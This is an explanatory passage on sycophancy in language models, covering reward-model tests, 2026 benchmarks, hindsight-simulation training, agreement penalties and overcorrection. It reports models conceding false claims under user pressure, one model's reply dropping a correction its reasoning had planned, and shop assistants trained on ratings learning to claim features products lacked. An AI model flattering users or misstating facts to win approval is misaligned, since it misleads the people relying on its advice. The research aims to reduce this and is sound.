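A company's reward model may not have the same effect as raw user ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward model trained on preferences) about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Opus 4.5 to generate 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. For each of these, they generated 32 answers with Sonnet 4.5 and used best-of-N sampling to see whether the preference model selected disempowering ones.

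The share of disempowering answers changed little as N grew. A selector that always avoided such answers would have made them much rarer, so the preference model often chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available. In the best-of-N formula, the covariance between disempowerment and a high reward rank was close to zero on average, though it could have been positive on some prompts and negative on others.

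The preference model thus looks better than users' ratings alone would suggest, but if a developer added a thumbs-up reward that favoured disempowering answers, the model would do little to offset it on prompts like these. The researchers note that their language-model grader was inconsistent, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

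### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which sound like the opposite fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes scores for Anthropic's larger models from the company's automated audit. The audit counts excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user did not ask for, and scores models from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over about 4,000 investigations of each. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, and the difference of 0.17 is hard to interpret without confidence intervals.

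A direct comparison with GPT-4o is harder to find. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for OpenAI's gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking. The lower scores would be a large improvement, but the page doesn't describe the test, and newer models have since replaced the ones listed.

The results of an independent test are much less flattering. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who is certain of something false and never gives way. The simulated user answers each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapses" when it states the user's view as true in its own voice, so a partial concession doesn't count. One set of 100 questions assumed a false factual claim, and another assumed a stereotype about a group of people. The table gives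 the percentage of questions on which each model had collapsed.

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include a few questions (2 to 8 per model) that the model did not answer correctly at the start. Leaving those out would hardly change the results.

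These percentages do not estimate how often people meet sycophancy in ordinary use, because almost nobody argues with a chatbot about a single fact for 25 turns. The judge also has 25 chances per conversation to report a collapse by mistake. A human checked 50 verdicts on each set of questions and agreed with 86% on false facts and 90% on stereotypes. Half of the checked verdicts were reported collapses, so even if every disagreement was a false alarm, at least 18 of the 25 checked collapses on false facts were genuine. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which may have favoured its own answers. Even without such bias, 100 questions are too few to rank it confidently against GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts.

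The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to dismiss because of such doubts. They also show that training an assistant does not inevitably make it give in under pressure, or at least that how much it gives in depends heavily on how a company trains it.

Among the models whose reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, disagreed for eleven turns with a user who insisted that traffic lights weigh cars. On the twelfth it agreed, although its reasoning had described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out. The researchers infer that the model chooses to please the user. The more cautious reading is that the correct fact was available to the model but did not determine its reply, much as with the shop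 assistant that could report its data sheet accurately in a multiple-choice test.

Sonnet 5 can do markedly better than its predecessor on Anthropic's audit for unprompted flattery and still give way on 74 of 100 questions in this test, which measures how long a model holds its position in an argument. The results are compatible because the two tests measure different behaviours.

### Whether developers still train on ratings

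None of these scores shows what causes the sycophancy, and outsiders know little about how much companies now rely on user ratings. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, but didn't say it would stop using thumbs ratings. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but doesn't mention user ratings, so they may or may not have been used. When *Science* published Cheng and colleagues' findings, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work to reduce sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, but companies can reduce sycophancy without giving up ratings.

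Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, write that human feedback is still central to training after pretraining, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. But "human feedback" includes the judgements of paid annotators, and the researchers discuss training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a possible source of bad incentives.

Meta's experiment comes closest to testing whether training on users' heart reactions makes an assistant more willing to endorse a false belief, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to those reactions. Running a standard sycophancy test on all three would have answered the question.

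## Ways to make the signal track outcomes

Developers can intervene at several points to make an assistant's training reflect how its advice turns out. Some methods address the judgement gap by showing raters the consequences of an answer, replacing the rater with an automatic check, or helping the rater find mistakes. Another corrects the learned reward before optimisation, without changing the ratings.

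### Rating an answer after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant answers, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback, and training continues with PPO or DPO as usual.

Their theory starts from the user's utility, which adds up the rewards he receives over the N steps after the conversation. A factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight:

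U = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^N·r_N.

The foresight value of a conversation is the average of U according to the user's beliefs when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average of U according to a world model that simulates the consequences. In both cases, the user's actions depend on what the assistant told him. But an answer can raise the hindsight value only by changing what he does, while it can raise the foresight value just by making him more optimistic.

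In the invented example from earlier, the business plan's true chance of success was 30%, but the user put it at 70%. 80% of users went ahead after an endorsement, compared with 30% after a warning. Suppose the assistant can also write a glowing endorsement that raises the user's estimate to 90% without changing how many users go ahead.

| Answer | Value by the user's forecast | Value if the world model puts success at 30% | Value if the world model puts success at 50% |
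|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15.6 | −3.6 | 6 |
| Endorsement | 41.6 | −9.6 | 16 |
| Glowing endorsement | 67.2 | −9.6 | 16 |

The exaggeration earns almost 26 extra points when raters go by their own forecasts, but none when they go by a simulated outcome, even if the world model is wrong. Liang and colleagues rightly stress this advantage. However, if the world model's estimate of the chance of success is 50%, the endorsement still scores higher than the warning, because investing is worthwhile on average whenever the chance exceeds 37.5%. Using that estimate would also reward the assistant for talking more people into the plan.

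The advantage depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of the assistant's claims. Suppose the assistant tells the man with the damp wall that his stain is old, and the world model simulates a dry wall because that claim is in its prompt. The assistant could then raise its reward just by making the claim. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

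That works in a shop, where a data sheet lists the facts about each product. For personal advice, the user's own messages may be the only description of his situation. The man's messages include his false belief that the leak has stopped, and if a world model's predictions were based on this belief, the sycophantic answer would look good again.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. If a rater sees N steps and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the unseen remainder can change the difference in utility between two outcomes by at most

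γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A long enough view therefore brings the rater's choices as close as one likes to those of somebody who saw everything. The theorem does not cover errors in what the rater sees.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three invented settings: restaurant recommendations, advice on online courses, and the online shop whose assistant falsely claimed that products had 8K screens. In each setting, the customer needed one particular feature, and only the assistant had the data sheet, which listed a price and eight features for each of three options.

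The training feedback came from Llama 3.1 70B playing the customers, not from people. Each customer talked to two competing assistants and chose the more satisfactory one. In the baseline, which the researchers call RLHF, the customer chose straight after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first decided what to buy and learned whether the product had the required feature. With "oracle hindsight", the customer received all the hindsight information. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

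The researchers scored the customer's purchase as follows:

- 0 if he bought nothing
- −1 if he bought something without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price he paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and he buys another 8K model for $1,860, his utility is 0.77. These are the results in the shop for Llama 2 7B:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
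|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Since a bad purchase scores −1 and nothing else scores below 0, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed and would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised utility above zero but lowered satisfaction somewhat. With Llama 3 8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses, and hindsight feedback improved utility.

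The researchers also tested whether training in the shop changed behaviour elsewhere. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. Both changes are in the expected direction but small. Average accuracy on four hallucination tests improved more clearly with hindsight feedback, from 0.44 to 0.50, and was almost unchanged with immediate feedback, at 0.43.

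### How real customers rated the assistants

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each try one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained by DPO on either immediate or partial-hindsight feedback. Each participant had a shopping task with a fixed requirement. They could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

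| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were too similar for a developer to choose between them on that basis. The first rating correlated with utility only among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant. Among the others, satisfaction was little or no guide to whether they had been well advised.

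This is good evidence that hindsight training can help people in a shop like this one. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and they chose from set questions with ready-made replies. The 200 participants covered only ten scenarios, so the sample is narrower than you might expect from its size. They also learned the result within minutes, as a plain yes or no.

### What the simulation leaves out

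Language models supplied all the training feedback, so it matters whether they judge as people do. Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare the assistants in each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with Llama's preference in all ten, and Llama's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, all ten would still match about one time in twenty.

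Using a less accurate world model reduced utility surprisingly little. After PPO, utility was 0.12 when Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model did. But simulating an outcome in the shop mostly means checking whether a product has a listed feature, and there is no such list for a quarrel between sisters or a bakery that hasn't opened. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query may not be enough to simulate complicated consequences that unfold in many stages.

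The rater also sees only the outcome of the customer's choice. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained assistant recommended a $950 model without mentioning a $770 one that also had them. The customer learned that his dishwasher had the right racks, so he had no reason to complain, although his utility was only 0.81. Oracle hindsight could expose the omission, but only where somebody knows how every alternative would have turned out.

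Comparisons can also favour bad advice when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a risky piece of advice gains the user 1 point nine times in ten and loses 100 points the tenth time, while a cautious answer always brings 0. The risky advice loses 9.1 points on average. But a Bradley-Terry rater who sees one simulated outcome per answer prefers it 73% of the time after a gain and almost never after a loss, or about 66% of the time overall, so the reward model learns to favour it. Showing the rater many simulated outcomes for each answer would correct this but require more computation.

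### Asking real users later

A developer could instead wait and ask users how things went. This requires no world model, and OpenAI has said it wants to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences to get feedback raises practical and ethical difficulties.

One difficulty is that detecting a difference in outcomes can take far more data than detecting a difference in immediate ratings. In the business plan example, the warning leads to results that are 6 points better on average than the endorsement's, but individual results range from −60 to 100. A developer would need follow-up data from about 1,300 users per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If only one user in ten replied to a follow-up message, the developer would have to contact 13,000 people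 per answer, and those who replied might not be typical. About 20 users per answer would be enough to detect the endorsement's 0.9-point advantage in immediate ratings, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

The developer would also have to assign the answers at random. Otherwise, the people who received a warning might, for example, have had worse plans to begin with than those who received an endorsement. But it's hard to defend giving hundreds of people an answer the developer suspects is worse when they may lose their savings. Random assignment is easier to defend for small matters, or when the developer doesn't know which answer is better.

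Follow-up is therefore better suited to checking a policy than to rewarding each answer. A developer could use a few thousand randomised follow-ups to find out whether a new version gives better advice about home repairs, but could not use them to separately reward each of the thousands of different answers that a policy produces in training.

### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards don't depend on the rater's beliefs. If a check gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, the reward gap for agreeing with a false belief is −1. At β = 4, training would reduce a policy's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 30% to less than 1%. When the user is right, the same check rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues would treat an automatic check that favours agreement with false beliefs as misspecified, because a correct check would distinguish correct answers from incorrect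 ones.

Such checks can cover factual questions with known answers, as well as code and mathematics. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-ended requests lack verifiable reasoning steps, which makes it hard to train good reasoning on them. Requests for personal advice often lack a verifiable final answer too.

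A model that learns to follow evidence in mathematics might also follow it when giving advice. There is some reason to doubt this, because OLMo 3 became more likely to agree with users' opinions during training on verifiable rewards, although nobody isolated the cause.

Beigi and colleagues supply a more controlled test of transfer. They rewarded small models for correct final answers to factual questions on which a user was misleading them. In one kind of conversation, the user challenged a correct answer, and in the other, the user put a mistake into the question. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 2 7B:

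| Test | No training | Trained on the other kind of conversation | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| User challenges a correct answer | 12.4% | 18.9% | 36.6% |
| User puts a mistake in the question | 6.8% | 14.2% | 28.0% |

Training on one kind of conversation improved results on the other kind only about a quarter to a third as much as training on that other kind directly. Both kinds involve short factual questions and a mistaken user, so they are much more alike than maths problems and marriage advice. Larger models might generalise better, but this result gives little support to the idea that rewarding correctness in one area will remove sycophancy everywhere.

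### Help for the rater

When no program can check an answer, another model might help a person check it. In assisted rating, the rater reads a second model's critique of possible mistakes before choosing. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other and a person decides which has the better case.

Both methods rely on the idea that people can follow a specific objection more easily than they can find one. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed about nine in ten factual errors in confident answers. A critique such as "this quotation does not appear in the passage" would have given them something to check in a few seconds. Time limits would also matter less, because raters would know where to look.

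If developers train a critic on whether raters find its critiques helpful, it may learn to write convincing objections to correct answers. In debate, an opponent can expose a bad objection, but training still rewards whichever argument persuades the judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models with no opponent learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Whether an opponent would have defeated those arguments depends on how much easier it is to expose a mistake than to defend it, which may vary by subject.

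Neither method provides missing facts, such as whether the man's pipe is still leaking. A critic can still point out that the assistant recommended a paint without asking whether anyone had checked for a leak, which might persuade a rater to prefer the other answer. Assistance therefore helps most when the rater has the evidence but lacks the skill or time to use it.

### AI judges and written principles

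A developer can also have a language model rate answers according to written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers in this way, and its comparisons are used to train a reward model. The developer can include an explicit principle that an answer should correct a user's mistake even if the correction is unwelcome. AI judges are also cheap, and they have no feelings that a correction could hurt. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods because it traces the bias to human preferences.

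But an AI judge may already have absorbed those preferences. Its developers trained it on human text, and probably also on human ratings or the output of models trained on such ratings. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which AI feedback gave results similar to those from human feedback. A judge that closely reproduces people's choices will also reproduce their mistakes, although this similarity is usually taken as a point in favour of AI judges.

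In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found mixed evidence. They asked a model to comment on a poem three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user said he really liked the poem, and once after he said he really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. If the model ignores the user's opinion, the comments it makes after hearing that opinion should be more positive than the one it made with no hint about equally often, whether he liked or disliked the poem. The difference between the two rates, called the positivity gap, measures how much his opinion affects the model's comments.

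When Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, the gap shrank as N grew. With UltraRM, which was trained on both human and AI preferences, the gap widened. We would expect this if the bias came from human raters. But Starling-RM was also smaller, with 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have been too weak to learn to favour sycophancy. A chat model that its developers had trained with Starling-RM was also slightly more sycophantic than the model they started from.

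The shop experiments suggest a different problem, which is that the judge may lack the information to check a claim. In their baseline, an AI judge supplied all the feedback, and the assistant still learned to make false claims. The judge played a customer who could not see the data sheet, so it could not tell a true claim about a screen from a false one, whether or not it was susceptible to flattery. An AI judge with the data sheet and a principle against unsupported claims could have rated the false ones lower.

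An AI judge can remove biases that come from courtesy or ignorance if its developers choose its principles well and it can draw on more knowledge than the raters it replaces. When nobody has the facts, the judge can still use its principles to reward good conduct, such as asking whether anyone has repaired the leak. But these principles, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards for a good assistant, do not close the judgement gap.

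### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making a policy more sycophantic.

Let p again be the share of the original policy's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(β·r) over its agreeing and correcting answers. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement, p / (1 − p), by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies the odds by a further e^(−β·λ). The two factors cancel when λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is no larger than m₀, RLHF does not increase agreement in the first place, and no penalty is necessary. Theorem 6 therefore gives

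λ* = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

By the same theorem, the resulting policy has a smaller KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum than any other policy that agrees with the false belief no more often than the original policy does. It keeps the relative probabilities that RLHF set between any two answers that correct the belief, and between any two that agree with it.

In the simple case where agreeing answers have a reward of 0.5 and corrections a reward of 0, the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty does depend on the pressure in the earlier example with a few exceptional answers, where every correction had a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers had a reward of 0 and 1% had a reward of 5. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 1.70 at β = 2. A developer who looked only at the mean rewards would have missed the need for a penalty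 at β = 2, because the means favour correction.

At β = 2, the penalty brings the share of answers that agree with the man's mistake back down from 93% to 30%. But over 99% of those answers are now the exceptional ones, which defend the mistake unusually well. These rose from 0.3% of all answers before training to almost 30% after it. The penalty limits how often the policy agrees with a false belief, but not how persuasively it does so.

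Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but not necessarily the rate on each prompt. In the earlier example, the reward gap was +1 for 35% of prompts and −0.2 for the rest. At β = 1, a penalty of about 0.28 holds average agreement at 30%, but the rate is still 47% on the prompts with the positive gap and drops to 21% on the others.

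#### What the penalty has to detect

To use the formula, a developer has to know whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues suggest several ways to detect agreement, such as an AI judge or a small classifier. They warn that people often imply their views without stating them, that neutral answers can be hard to tell from mild endorsements, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

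Detecting false beliefs is at least as hard. Developers can do it for a training set of factual questions with known answers, but for most advice it requires knowledge that the raters lacked. If a developer applied the penalty to every prompt, it would also suppress agreement with users who are right. Suppose a policy agrees with correct users 90% of the time and the reward model otherwise scores agreement and disagreement equally. A penalty of 0.5 at β = 4 would cut that rate to 55%.

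Papadatos and Freedman ran into this problem when they built a similar penalty. They trained a probe on the internal activity of a reward model to score each answer for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. Their first training examples were survey questions on which the assistant either shared the user's opinion or did not. A probe trained on these alone scored any agreement as sycophantic, so the penalty would have applied even when an assistant agreed that the earth is round.

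They therefore added examples about film reviews. A user said whether a review was positive or negative, and the assistant's answer counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. Two more sets of open-ended examples brought the training data to about 400 items, and the finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

The penalty worked in the test on 300 poems. As N increased from 1 to 32, best-of-N made comments on the poems depend more on the user's opinion with the original UltraRM reward, but less with the penalised reward. Shapira and colleagues regard this as empirical support for the single-penalty version of their method.

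That support is only partial, because liking a poem isn't a false belief. The experiment shows that subtracting a signal of agreement can reduce agreement, which is close to what its design would lead one to expect. Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether the comments stayed as useful, or whether the penalised assistant still agreed with users who were right about a fact. They also used best-of-N, which only selects among ordinary answers, whereas training could push a policy towards unusual answers that score highly on the reward model and that the probe doesn't detect. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training either, and say that the more important question is whether it would preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

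### Overcorrection

An assistant that never changes its answer when a user disagrees would score perfectly on many tests of sycophancy, but it would also stick to its mistakes when users correct them. Researchers call this overcorrection, and several have measured it.

Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hesitant message in which the user suggested the correct answer. They compared how often different versions of the model accepted it. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, next to its accuracy when the user had put a mistake in the question:

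| Method | Correct despite the user's mistake | Accepts the user's valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reward for correct final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Reward for useful reasoning steps as well | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The model that only reasoned step by step accepted most suggestions, good or bad. Fine-tuning it to disagree made it more accurate when the user was wrong, but it then rejected more than half of the valid corrections. After the same fine-tuning, Mistral 7B accepted only 27% of them. No acceptance rate was reported for the unmodified models, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning reduced acceptance.

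Models rewarded for correct final answers also had low acceptance, although this reward doesn't itself favour disagreement. This may be because the training conversations contained misleading users and no helpful ones, so a model could earn the reward by ignoring the user. Beigi and colleagues' method, the last in the table, used similar conversations and did much better. It searches for different lines of reasoning and rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Its results suggest that a model can learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones, at least on factual questions for which the developer has an answer key.

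Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also overcorrect. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates. This instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user, but it made Llama more sycophantic. A prompt that guided the models through counterfactual reasoning brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most cases.

#### Why resistance spreads

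In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer an explanation for these side effects. They see agreement with a user's false claim as one case of models revising an answer in light of new information in the prompt, which they do all the time. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a claim that contradicted the model's answer, and varied who made the claim. Half of the claims were right.

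Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but such a test would not show that it seems to have been generally unlikely to change its answers. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two sources but gave both too much weight.

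This contrast might arise because some models held their first answer more firmly than others, so the researchers also looked at changes within a single model. Prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also reduced deference to reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

They then searched two small open models for the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the search for sycophancy with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours depend only partly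 on the same weights.

Sycophancy may not be simply a bid for approval. In one test, models followed the user's mistakes about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases they were also told that only correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to seek approval. The test also doesn't rule out an influence from human ratings, which may have taught the models during training how much weight to give a user's word. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

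The account also applies only to factual claims. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same weights produce excessive praise or validation of a user's conduct, so a fix for factual claims might have no effect on flattery, or vice versa.

How much a model loses by resisting users may also depend on how much it can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted the right answers that models abandoned after a challenge and the wrong ones they corrected, and found that the balance changed with how long the reply could be. When a model had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could lead it to find its own mistake. A test that allows only a one-word answer could therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

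When an assistant gives advice, the harm from overcorrection depends on what the user is likely to know. The man with the damp wall may be wrong about what causes stains, and the assistant should not change its view on that just because he insists. But if he says that a plumber replaced the pipe last week, he is giving the assistant information it could only get from him, and it should help him choose a paint.
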